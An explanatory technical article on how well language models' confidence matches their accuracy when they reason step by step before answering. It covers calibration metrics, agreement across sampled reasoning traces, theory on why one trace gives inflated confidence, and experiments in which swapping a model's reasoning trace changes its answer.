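# Calibration of Final Answers Reached After Chain-of-Thought Reasoning

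## What is predicted: the final answer, one reasoning trace and many

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70 per cent probability happen about 70 per cent of the time. Meteorologists had a score for probability forecasts by 1950. Researchers now test the calibration of language models by checking, for example, whether about 70 per cent of the answers a model gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct.

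A calibration test is harder to set up when a model writes out its reasoning before giving a final answer, as many current models do. If a user repeats the question, the model may reason differently and reach a different answer. "The chance that the answer is correct" can then mean the chance for the answer already given or the chance for a new attempt, and the two can differ greatly.

### From question to answer

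A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the text so far. In sampling, software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a text of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36.

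A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. At temperature 1 the software uses them unchanged. Lower values favour the tokens that are already likely, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so repeated runs give roughly the same text. Any figure for how often a model reaches an answer therefore applies only to the temperature used.

Chain-of-thought prompting instructs the model to work step by step before it answers. Developers have since trained models to do this at length without the instruction. The reasoning trace, z, is the working between the question x and the final answer a. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) points out that the split between trace and answer is only a convention for reading the output, since the model assigns probability to one long sequence of tokens, and that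 in many reasoning models a special marker shows where the trace ends.

Counting answers also requires grouping different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample many responses at temperature 1 and use a second, strong model to reduce each one to a short answer before counting. This works for numbers, names and multiple-choice letters, but less well for programs and proofs, where the same solution can take many forms and an exact-match count treats each form as a separate answer.

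### Calibration and its scores

A model is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the simplest case. If an answer has confidence 0.7, the confidence is off by 0.3 when the answer is right and by 0.7 when it is wrong. If seven out of ten such answers are right, accuracy equals confidence.

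In practice confidences rarely coincide exactly, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the mean confidence there. Points on the diagonal show calibration and points below it show overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal, in which each bin counts in proportion to its size:

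ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

ECE depends on how answers are binned. In an example from *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024), one bin holds equal numbers of answers with confidence 0.35 and 0.65, and half of each group is correct. The two errors of 0.15 cancel, so the bin adds nothing to ECE. ECE also depends on sample size. A perfectly calibrated model that gives confidence 0.7 to ten answers gets exactly seven right only about 27 per cent of the time, and every other result adds to its ECE. Lane therefore warns against comparing ECE between test sets of different sizes. More refined estimators do not fully solve these problems. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate the squared-error version of ECE from data without some assumption about how accuracy varies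 with confidence.

ECE may also fall without any improvement in the model's confidences. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained small models from the Qwen3 family with a reward only for correct final answers. On the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA, the ECE of the smallest model fell from 29.9 to 24.4 percentage points. Almost all its confidences were still near 1, but its accuracy had risen from 67.5 to 73.7 per cent, which alone narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. Yaldiz and colleagues recommend reading ECE together with the reliability diagram and a histogram of the confidences, which would have shown this.

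The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its great merit is that it rewards honesty. If the true probability of a correct answer is q and the model states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

and since only (p − q)² depends on p, the minimum lies at p = q. Scores with this property are called strictly proper, and the proof explains why training methods often use the Brier score as a reward for stated confidence.

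The score's weakness is that the term q(1 − q) in the same line remains even for a forecaster who knows every probability exactly, and it is large when outcomes are uncertain. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) simulated two medical prediction problems. Exact probabilities scored a median of 0.168 on one problem, while forecasts that were uniformly too high by 0.1 scored 0.064 on the other. A lower Brier score on an easier set of questions is therefore not evidence of better confidence.

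AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves it unchanged. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes a set of 10,000 answers for which AUROC is 1 but no confidence exceeds 0.001, so a user who took the confidences at face value would discard every answer.

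Three invented models show the differences. Each answers the same 100 questions and gets the same 70 right. The "constant" model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, the model's average accuracy. The "sorting" model gives 0.9 to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 0.4 to the other 40, of which 16 are right. The "inflated" model sorts the answers into the same two groups but gives the first 0.99 and the second 0.90.

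| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.7 on all answers | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Sorting | 0.9 or 0.4 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Inflated | 0.99 or 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.79 |

The constant and sorting models have the same ECE, although the constant model offers no help in finding the 30 wrong answers. The sorting and inflated models have the same AUROC, although the inflated model gives 0.90 to a group of answers that are mostly wrong. The Brier score differs for all three, but by itself it does not show what is at fault. Lane describes a standard decomposition that separates the causes. The score equals a calibration error, minus the resolution, which measures how well the model separates likely from unlikely successes, plus a term for the difficulty of the questions. This gives 0.105 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.255 for the inflated model and 0 − 0 + 0.21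 = 0.21 for the constant model. The inflated model ranks answers better, but its overstatement makes its total worse.

### Five quantities that pass for "confidence"

The scores above need a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong for each item. With reasoning models, it is easy to pair a confidence in one quantity with a verdict on another, because at least five quantities have similar names.

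The answer-token probability, p(a|x,z), is the probability that the model gives its final answer a, given the question x and a particular reasoning trace z. For a multiple-choice letter, it is the probability of one token, and for a longer answer, it is the product of the token probabilities. It measures how strongly the trace leads to the answer, so a trace that makes an early mistake and then reasons consistently from it can lead to a wrong answer with a probability close to 1.

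The marginal answer probability, p(a|x), is the probability that the model ends at answer a by any route:

p(a|x) = Σ p(z|x) × p(a|x,z), summed over all traces z.

There are far too many possible traces to add up, so researchers sample some and take the share that ends at a. This share is called the agreement rate, or self-consistency, and the answer with the largest share is the plurality answer. The marginal describes the model's behaviour, not whether a is correct.

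The success rate is the probability that one fresh attempt at the question is correct, which makes it the marginal probability of the correct answer. Calculating it requires an answer key. In *CALIBER*, a method for training models to state their confidence, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) sample several attempts at the same question and use the fraction that are correct as the estimate. They note that this estimate describes the current model and is not a fixed measure of the question's difficulty.

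A different quantity is the probability that the given answer is correct once its trace is known. Finlay and colleagues write it as P(c = 1|x, z, ŷ), where c marks a correct answer and ŷ is the answer given. *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes uncertainty about a question before any particular trace from uncertainty given the trace that the model wrote. The trace is evidence about the answer, so a good forecaster should lower the probability if the trace contains an arithmetic slip and raise it if the trace contains a successful check of the result.

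The last quantity is the probability that the plurality answer, the most common one across samples, is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues test this form of calibration, using the plurality answer's share of the samples as the confidence and checking whether that answer is correct. The accuracy they report is therefore that of a vote, which may differ a good deal from the accuracy of a single attempt.

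The last two quantities depend on what the person assigning them knows. If a question has one right answer, the probability that a given answer is correct is 0 or 1 for someone with the answer key. A value such as 0.6 is the probability for someone without the key, and it can be checked only over many questions or many traces that look alike to that person.

### Ten traces, worked through

Suppose a model answers an arithmetic problem ten times. Six traces end at 42, three at 36 and one at 40, and the model gives each answer a probability of 0.99 after the trace that led to it. Probabilities this high are realistic. When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from three small models on two tasks, between 94.6 and 99.9 per cent of the responses had an answer-token probability above 0.99.

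The agreement rates are 0.6 for 42, 0.3 for 36 and 0.1 for 40. Averaging the token probabilities over the ten traces gives nearly the same estimate of the marginal. The six traces that end at 42 each contribute 0.99 and the other four at most 0.01 each, so the average for 42 is between 0.594 and 0.598. The table treats the ten traces as representative and gives all five quantities, first with 42 as the right answer and then with 36.

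| Quantity | If 42 is right | If 36 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 0.99 on every trace | 0.99 on every trace |
| Marginal answer probability | about 0.6 for 42, 0.3 for 36, 0.1 for 40 | the same |
| Success rate | about 0.6 | about 0.3 |
| Answer given is correct | 1 for the six traces ending at 42, 0 for the other four | 1 for the three traces ending at 36, 0 for the other seven |
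| Plurality answer (42) is correct | 1 | 0 |

The upper two rows are the same whichever answer is correct, because they describe only what the model does. The success rate equals the agreement rate of the most common answer in one column and is half of it in the other. The two rates are probably so easily confused because they match whenever the most common answer is right.

If 42 is right, six of the ten attempts are correct. When the model reports 0.99 on each attempt, the gap between confidence and accuracy is then 0.39 and the Brier score is 0.392. Reporting the success rate of 0.6 instead would lower the Brier score to 0.24. If 36 is right, the success rate is 0.3, and reporting it instead of 0.99 would lower the Brier score from 0.686 to 0.21. In both cases the AUROC for the answer-token probability is 0.5, because that probability is the same for all ten traces.

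If each trace's confidence is the agreement rate of its own answer, the Brier score is 0.124 if 42 is right and 0.364 if 36 is right. This is better than giving every trace a confidence of 0.3 in the first case but worse in the second, where the highest confidence goes to a wrong answer. Extra sampling would not change that, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the marginal distribution over answers, which favours 42.

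Checking whether an agreement rate of 0.6 is calibrated takes many questions. Take 100 questions on which the model's attempts split six to three to one among three answers, and suppose these shares are calibrated for every answer, so the most common answer is right on 60 questions, the runner-up on 30 and the rarest on 10. (Lane calls this multiclass calibration. Most studies check only the top answer.) A vote is then right on 60 questions. A single attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 on the questions where the most common answer is right, 0.3 where the runner-up is right and 0.1 where the rarest is right, which averages 0.46. Someone who can't tell these three groups apart should therefore forecast 0.46 for a single attempt before seeing the trace. The forecast should rise to 0.6 if the attempt ends at the most common answer and drop to 0.3 if it ends at the runner-up. The answer-token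 probability is 0.99 throughout. A later section derives the general inequality between the confidence of one trace and the average over many.

Ten samples also give an imprecise estimate of agreement. The standard error on a share of 0.6 is about 0.15, and the share can only move in steps of 0.1. Partly for this reason, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC rather than ECE or the Brier score to compare agreement with stated confidence. AUROC is suited to comparing how well the two signals rank answers, but it doesn't show whether a user can take "six out of ten" to mean 60 per cent.

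### Who can see which number

The developer of a model, or anyone who runs a model with published weights, can compute the answer-token probability, sample as many traces as the budget allows and read the model's internal activations. Outsiders who use a commercial model often see neither its token probabilities nor its full traces. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) estimated answer probabilities from ten samples, on the grounds that many commercial models offered no per-token probabilities, whereas Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) consider output-token probabilities mostly accessible even through commercial interfaces. Access varies between providers.

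Not having the answer token's probability may matter little, since in the ten-trace example it would have been 0.99 every time. Losing the trace is more serious, because methods that reread it with another model need its text. Li and colleagues, for example, estimate a closed model's reliability by running two open models over its written reasoning and counting the tokens where the two strongly disagree.

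An ordinary user is left with agreement and stated confidence. Measuring agreement takes only repeated runs in fresh conversations, but ten runs cost ten times as much as one. Agreement is also informative only if the sampling has some randomness. If the provider fixes the temperature near 0, the ten traces will be nearly identical and the agreement rate will approach 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

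Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes in its reply, such as "I am 80 per cent sure". It is easy to obtain, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that it should be tested in its own right because users see the generated text but not the probabilities behind it. They also note that it changes with the wording of the prompt, and that a bad number may come from a poor estimate of the model's own reliability or from a failure to put a good estimate into words. A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse. Users also cannot look up how far to trust the statements of a given product. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash,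 although those reports contained dozens of capability and safety results.

The training target also depends on when the model states its confidence. Before reasoning, the model can only forecast its success rate, but after answering it can take the trace into account. In the ten-trace example, where 42 is the right answer, the ideal confidence before reasoning would be 0.6 on every attempt. After the answer, it would be 1 on the six attempts that ended at 42 and 0 on the four that did not.

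## Theory: why one trace gives too much confidence and when averaging repairs it

In the ten-trace example, the model gave its answer a probability of 0.99 on every attempt, although at most six of the ten attempts reached the same answer. A short general argument explains why the probability after a single trace is higher than the rate of agreement between attempts.

### One trace against the average of many

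Take a question x and let a* be its plurality answer, the answer with the highest marginal probability. After any particular trace z, some answer has the highest probability, and that probability is at least as large as the one for a*:

max_a p(a|x,z) ≥ p(a*|x,z).

Now average both sides over all the traces the model might write, weighting each trace by its probability. The right-hand side becomes p(a*|x), which is the largest marginal probability, so

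E_z[max_a p(a|x,z)] ≥ max_a p(a|x),

where E_z stands for the average over traces. The two sides are equal only if a* is the top answer, or ties for the top, after every trace the model could write.

Suppose a model gives answer A probability 0.8 and answer B 0.2 after half of its traces, and gives A 0.4 and B 0.6 after the other half. The top probabilities average 0.7, but the marginal probability of A is only 0.6. If the model had instead given A 0.6 and B 0.4 after the second half, both figures would be 0.7. The gap therefore comes entirely from traces that favour an answer other than a*, which is A here.

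This compares two confidences with each other, and neither with the truth. The success rate supplies the link. It is the marginal probability of the correct answer, so it cannot exceed the marginal probability of the most likely answer:

success rate ≤ max_a p(a|x) ≤ E_z[max_a p(a|x,z)].

If a question has one correct answer, the model's average top probability after a trace is at least as high as its accuracy on that question. This assumes that the software samples the final answer from p(a|x,z). If the software always took the top answer, a model that gave the correct answer a probability of 0.6 after every trace would be right every time and look underconfident. The choice between sampling and taking the top answer matters little when the top probability after a trace is close to 1.

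The chain also separates the excess confidence that averaging removes from the excess that remains. The table shows three invented questions, each with a mean answer-token probability of 0.99.

| Question | Success rate | Largest marginal | Excess that averaging removes | Excess that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly every trace is right | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 40 per cent of traces are right, and the errors are all different | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0 |
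| 85 per cent of traces make the same mistake | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.75 |

Averaging works very well on the second question and hardly helps on the third. On both, a user who saw only one trace would get a confidence of 0.99.

### When every trace settles its answer

Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of at least 1 − ε after every trace, with ε very small. All the answers then fall into the highest confidence bin, so ECE is the difference between mean confidence, which is near 1, and accuracy. This puts ECE within ε of the error rate. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time, for example, has an ECE of about 30 percentage points. The Brier score also approaches the error rate as ε shrinks, because each correct answer has a squared error near 0 and each wrong one has a squared error near 1.

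The small Qwen3 model that Yaldiz and colleagues trained on CommonsenseQA was close to this limit, with an ECE about two to three points below its error rate both before and after training. ECE then adds little to accuracy. AUROC can still vary, because the difference between confidences of 0.9990 and 0.9999 may separate right from wrong answers even when both are far too high. Models can reach the limit quickly. When *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) kept one earlier trace and answer in a vision-language model's context and asked it to reason again, the log-probability of the new answer rose almost to zero, a probability of almost 1.

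The uncertainty that disappears from the answer token is still present earlier in the trace. If two ways of solving a problem are about equally probable, the tokens that commit the trace to one of them have probabilities that reflect this. By the time the model writes the answer, that choice is part of the context. The joint probability of a trace z and its answer a, given a problem x, is p(z|x) × p(a|x,z). *PiCSAR* (2025), a method for choosing among several sampled reasoning chains, scores each chain by the logarithms of both factors.

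Multiplying by the trace's probability does not give the probability that the answer is correct, however, because much of the variation between traces is in wording. A trace of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 10⁻²³ even if its arithmetic is flawless. To get the answer's probability, one has to add up the probabilities of all the traces that reach that answer. This sum is the marginal.

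### Why calibration on human text does not carry over

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next token in text that people wrote. Its loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. This log loss is a strictly proper score, like the Brier score, so its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows. Base models, which have had only this training, are typically calibrated token by token, but they can still be badly overconfident about their final answers.

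But token-by-token calibration concerns what comes next in a text. Suppose a web page sets out a problem, a worked solution and the answer 42. Once the solution has reached "so the total is", the next token is nearly certain, and a model that gives 42 a probability of 0.99 is well calibrated, whether or not 42 solves the problem. That probability is a forecast of the conclusion the writer will draw from the working. In a textbook the working is nearly always right, so the probability is also a good estimate of the chance that the answer is correct. A model's own working may be wrong more often, and the same 0.99 can then be too high an estimate of that chance.

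Even a perfect imitator of human writing would have this problem. Suppose 100 people write out a solution, and 70 reach the right answer while 30 make a mistake and reason consistently from it to a wrong one. The imitator writes solutions in the same proportions. After writing the working, it gives its conclusion a probability near 1, but it is right 70 per cent of the time. Its marginal probability for the correct answer, averaged over the solutions it could write, is 0.7, which matches how often it is right.

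Real models also imitate human text imperfectly, and their errors can build up during generation. In pretraining, a bad prediction at one position doesn't affect the next, because the next context is again human text. When the model generates text, each token it samples becomes part of the context for later ones. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studies this effect by comparing a model's log loss on human text with its entropy per token (how spread out its probabilities are) on text it generates. In a calibrated model the two are equal.

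A model's entropy and log loss can differ even when the model predicts human text very well. Cao and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Braverman and colleagues, which shows that if a model's divergence from the true distribution is ε, its entropy at step t can differ from the log loss by as much as ε + √(εt). With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.11 at the first token and about 1 at the hundredth. This is a worst case, but the bound grows with length, and reasoning traces are long.

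Cao and colleagues gave base models from four families 128 tokens of an encyclopaedia passage, a story or a program and let them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly, but the entropy of the models' own continuations rose steadily. On prose, larger models drifted about as fast as smaller ones, while on code they drifted moderately less. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy but worsened the log loss on human text, and the largest tuned models ended with too little entropy.

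These tests used no reasoning traces and measured uncertainty about tokens, not final answers. They do show that a model with good probabilities on human text can have poor ones on text it generates. The error can go in either direction, since the base models became too uncertain and the largest tuned models too certain.

### What averaging leaves wrong

Averaging over traces removes only the overconfidence that comes from ignoring disagreement between traces, because it doesn't check answers against the correct ones. If the model habitually uses the wrong conversion factor for a unit, the averaged probability of a wrong answer will stay high however many traces are included.

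The marginal also changes with settings unrelated to the truth, such as the temperature. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) criticise the common practice of fixing the sampling temperature by rule of thumb when estimating confidence in an answer's meaning, and propose adjusting the temperature of the token probabilities instead.

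A method from Arzhantsev and colleagues shows the arbitrariness clearly, though they aim to improve answers, not calibration. They treat the trace as a hidden variable, raise the marginal probability of each answer to a power K and rescale the results to sum to 1. For a whole number K, an answer's new probability is proportional to the chance that K independent attempts all reach it. Marginals of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 when K is 2, and the top answer reaches 0.94 when K is 4. As K grows, the result approaches a plain vote.

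The top answer is the same for every K, so whether it is correct doesn't depend on K. At most one of 0.6, 0.78 and 0.94 can therefore match how often such answers are correct. Finding out which one does, if any, requires checking such answers against known ones.

### When agreement should be calibrated

If averaging over traces does not itself calibrate the marginal, any calibration must come from training. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a mechanism by which ordinary pretraining could produce it. They measure confidence as the plurality answer's share of the samples, which is already an average over traces, so any miscalibration they find is what remains after averaging.

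The theory starts from a rule B that sorts responses into answer classes, for instance by putting all wordings of "Paris" together. The probability of a class is the total probability of all the texts in it, which turns the language model into a classifier. A model is calibrated under B if its top class is correct as often as that class's probability indicates. B can be any such rule, and a model may be calibrated under one rule but not another.

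Nakkiran and colleagues then connect calibration to the training loss. Suppose that on questions where the model gives the top class probability 0.7, that class is correct only 60 per cent of the time. A simple adjustment on those questions would lower the model's log loss. Multiplying the probability of every text in the top class by 0.64, then rescaling so that the total is 1, would reduce the class probability from 0.7 to 0.6. The part of the log loss that depends on the choice of class would fall from 0.696 to 0.673, and the relative probabilities of the texts within each class would not change.

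More generally, as one starts to raise the weight of the top class, the rate at which the expected log loss changes is

confidence − accuracy.

Reducing the weight lowers the loss if confidence is too high, and raising it lowers the loss if confidence is too low. Because the loss is convex in the size of the adjustment, it reaches its minimum only where confidence equals accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues call a model locally loss-optimal if no adjustment of this family lowers its loss. They prove that, for any rule B, a model is locally loss-optimal if and only if its top class is calibrated, and that a model close to having one property is close to having the other.

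To conclude from this equivalence that a real model is calibrated, they also assume that pretraining has already made any simple change to the model's probabilities that would reduce the loss. This assumption is informal, though earlier theorems on neural networks partially support it. It is also modest, because it does not require the model to be close to the best possible overall.

The remaining issue is which adjustments are easy for a model that writes one token at a time. To reduce the weight of all "Paris" answers, the model has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards, before it has named any city. Let f be the factor for the top class, such as 0.64, and let g be the probability that the response will end in the top class if a given token comes next. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the adjusted probability of the token is proportional to

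original probability × (1 + (f − 1) × g).

A token that makes the top answer certain (g = 1) has its probability multiplied by 0.64, a token that leaves it at even odds (g = 0.5) has its probability multiplied by 0.82, and a token that rules it out (g = 0) keeps its original weight. The factor f is easy to compute from g, but it also depends on the top class's overall probability, so the model needs that number before it writes anything.

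A base model should therefore be calibrated under B if it can easily predict, from the question alone, the distribution of its own answers. Researchers can check this main condition of the theory without an answer key, because the model does not have to predict the correct answer, although measuring calibration itself does require one.

For "What is the capital of France?", the condition is easy to meet, since the model has little to decide except the phrasing. For a mathematics problem with ten steps, it usually fails, because the steps are the computation that produces the answer, and a model that could predict where they lead would not need to write them. An adjustment that depends on g is then hard to learn, so pretraining may not produce it. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration once the model reasons, but it does not predict whether the model will be overconfident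 or underconfident.

The argument also assumes training with log loss, so it does not cover models trained afterwards with reinforcement learning or on human preferences. It further assumes that the questions resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues name TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions, as a case where their theory allows miscalibration. If people often write down a false belief, a model that imitates them faithfully gives it a large share. Finally, the argument covers only the top answer, because calibrating the share of every possible answer would require a family of adjustments too large to learn.

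### How the predictions fared

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in over 650 evaluations of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two datasets of math problems, GSM8K (grade-school) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level), and two of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each model saw five worked examples in the desired style and then answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on the math datasets only, after chain-of-thought reasoning. The researchers drew 50 responses per question at temperature 1 and measured calibration with a smoothed form of ECE that has no hard bin edges.

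Base models that answered immediately were well calibrated in nearly all cases, whether they replied in a word or in a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters did about as well as large ones. A sentence can phrase the same answer in many ways, so the similar results for the two styles support the claim that calibration depends on how predictable the answer is, not how predictable its wording is.

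The base models were calibrated on both mathematics sets when they answered immediately but poorly calibrated when they used chain of thought, so the subject matter does not explain the miscalibration. For Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on OpenMathInstruct-2, the smoothed ECE was between 0.02 and 0.03 for immediate answers and about 0.2 after reasoning. Immediate answers to hard problems are often wrong, but the low calibration error means that the samples disagreed about as much as they should have.

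Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated in every style, usually through overconfidence. Such models differ from their base versions in many ways at once, so Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three models from one lineage. The first was the base model, Mistral-7B. The second added supervised fine-tuning, which uses log loss on example responses. The third then added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred response in each pair. The DPO version was markedly worse calibrated than the other two. This fits the prediction that moving away from log loss removes the pressure towards calibration. However, the comparison covers only one lineage, and the preference data may have had effects apart from the change of objective.

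In the most direct test of the condition, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter on GSM8K for each response style of five Qwen2.5 base models. LoRA adds a small set of trainable weights to a model and leaves the original weights fixed. Each adapter learned to produce the original model's final answer from the question alone, using 50 sampled answers per question as training data. For chain-of-thought responses, this meant giving the answer that the reasoning would have reached without doing the reasoning. The score was the adapter's log loss on 2,000 held-out questions minus the entropy of the original model's answers, which is the lowest loss any predictor could achieve.

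The original model was well calibrated where that gap was small. The large gaps and large calibration errors occurred in the chain-of-thought runs and in the smallest model's full-sentence answers. This pattern fits the theory, but it rests on 15 points from one dataset. Most of the contrast is between answering with and without reasoning, so some other effect of reasoning on calibration could produce a similar pattern.

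### Why reasoning base models look underconfident

After chain of thought, the base models tended to be underconfident. This is compatible with the inequality because the two comparisons use different quantities. The inequality relates the answer-token probability after one trace to the accuracy of one attempt, while Nakkiran and colleagues compare the plurality share with the accuracy of the vote.

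On GSM8K the plurality answer was almost always right, even though only a weak plurality of the samples gave it. Arithmetic slips would produce this pattern because they lead to many different wrong numbers. Suppose each attempt is right with probability 0.6 and the wrong answers are all different. The plurality answer over 50 samples is then almost always right, but its share of the samples is only about 0.6, so using that share as the confidence makes the vote underconfident by about 0.4. For a single attempt, 0.6 is exactly the right confidence, and an answer-token probability of 0.99 would be far too high. The same model can therefore be both underconfident and overconfident on the same question, depending on which confidence measure is compared with which outcome.

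In this situation, giving the plurality answer more weight would lower the log loss considerably. According to the theory, training may not have made this change because the model would have to predict, at the start of a trace, which openings lead to the answer its traces reach most often. The rising entropy that Cao and colleagues found in base models' own text may add to the scatter, though neither study tested that connection.

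Instruction-tuned models with chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. A plausible reason is that samples more often reach the same wrong answer on harder problems, as in the last row of the table of invented questions. The agreement rate is then lower than the vote's accuracy on problems where wrong answers differ and higher where they match, so no single correction to it will suit both.

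### What averaging throws away

Even a perfectly calibrated average has a cost, because it gives the same forecast whatever the trace contains. The law of total variance puts a figure on the loss. Let Y be 1 if an attempt is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who sees only the question and forecasts perfectly gives the success rate, q = P(Y = 1|x). Someone who also reads the trace and its answer, and forecasts perfectly from both, gives r = P(Y = 1|x,z). Averaged over traces, r equals q, and the law states that

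q(1 − q) = E_z[r(1 − r)] + E_z[(r − q)²].

The left-hand side is the expected Brier score of the forecast based only on the question. The first term on the right is the expected score of the forecast that also uses the trace. The second term cannot be negative, so using the trace never worsens a perfect forecaster's expected score, and it improves the score whenever some traces are more likely than others to lead to a correct answer.

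Suppose half of a model's traces on a question include a check of the result and succeed 90 per cent of the time, while the other half succeed 30 per cent of the time. The overall success rate is 0.6, and always forecasting 0.6 gives an expected Brier score of 0.24. Forecasting 0.9 or 0.3 according to the trace gives 0.15. The difference of 0.09 is the second term, which is the square of the 0.3 distance between each forecast and the average.

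Calibration in the ordinary sense is not enough for this result. The invented "constant" model, which gave every answer 0.7, was calibrated and would gain nothing from reading the traces. The forecast must be right given everything the forecaster has read. An imperfect reader of traces, whose forecast is p, has an expected score of

E_z[r(1 − r)] + E_z[(p − r)²],

and so beats the perfect question-only forecast in this example only if the mean squared error of p against r is below 0.09.

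The answer-token probability fails this test by a wide margin, although the model computes it from the whole trace. It is 0.99 for every trace, which is close to right for the traces with a check and 0.69 too high for the others, so its mean squared error against r is 0.242 and its Brier score is 0.392. Reading the trace improves a forecast only when the reader treats the working as possible evidence against the answer.

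## Experiments that change the reasoning text or the speaker

If the answer-token probability measures only how strongly a reasoning trace leads to its answer, replacing the trace should change the answer but leave the probability high. Researchers can test this by editing the trace while keeping the model and the question fixed. If the answer changes, the edit caused it, and a correlation between traces and confidences cannot show this causal link. Other experiments change who appears to have given the answer or which phrases the model uses while it reasons.

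### Swapping the trace

Yaldiz and colleagues ran such a test on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models answered five-option everyday questions from CommonsenseQA and labelled messages from an OpenAI moderation dataset as "Safe" or "Unsafe". The researchers call their starting models "base" models, but these were released versions that already reason on request.

They first looked for traces that end in moderate confidence, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the model sometimes shows already. They found very few. Nearly all of the 64 samples they drew per question had an answer-token probability above 0.99, whether the answer was right or wrong.

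The swap experiment used questions that a model had answered with a confidence near 1. It replaced the model's trace with one from another question in the same dataset that had led to a different label, and the model then answered again at temperature 0. The three models switched to the new trace's label in 92.2, 96.9 and 99.4 per cent of cases on CommonsenseQA, and in 100, 92.4 and 96.9 per cent on the moderation set. The probability of the new label was again close to 1.

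Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that when the model generates the answer token, it copies the conclusion of the trace without evaluating it.

How widely this conclusion applies depends on where the swapped traces came from. Suppose a question asks where to keep a lizard, and the new trace is about umbrellas and ends with option B. If the model then answers B with near certainty, that is strong evidence that it is copying the trace's conclusion, since the trace has nothing to do with the question. It is weaker evidence of how the model would respond to a plausible but flawed argument on the right question, which a user is more likely to face. The 64 samples help here, because they show that a model's own traces on a question also end near certainty when they are wrong. Swapping two traces that reached different answers to the same question would have been a cleaner test.

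The short answer lists also make copying easy. "B" is a possible answer to every CommonsenseQA question, whereas a number from one arithmetic problem may make no sense in another. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes a related test that replaced each of 128 traces with five traces of similar length from other questions. It was meant to rule out "invisible reasoning", where a model uses the trace as extra room for computation and the words don't matter. The probability of the original answer fell on average in every model, so the words did matter. The test did not measure whether the models switched to the other trace's answer.

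Smaller edits can have much less effect. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues, who found that cutting short or corrupting a model's own trace often left the answer unchanged, though this varied by task. The model may be able to answer without the missing part, or the damaged trace may still point to the same conclusion. The flip rates of 92 to 100 per cent therefore apply to replacing a whole trace, and come from models of at most 8 billion parameters in one family.

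### Calibration error close to the error rate

If every answer has a confidence near 1, ECE should be close to the error rate, as the previous section derived. On CommonsenseQA, the three starting models had ECEs of 29.9, 21.0 and 16.8 percentage points, close to their error rates of 32.5, 23.0 and 19.5 per cent. The larger models had a lower ECE mainly because they made fewer mistakes.

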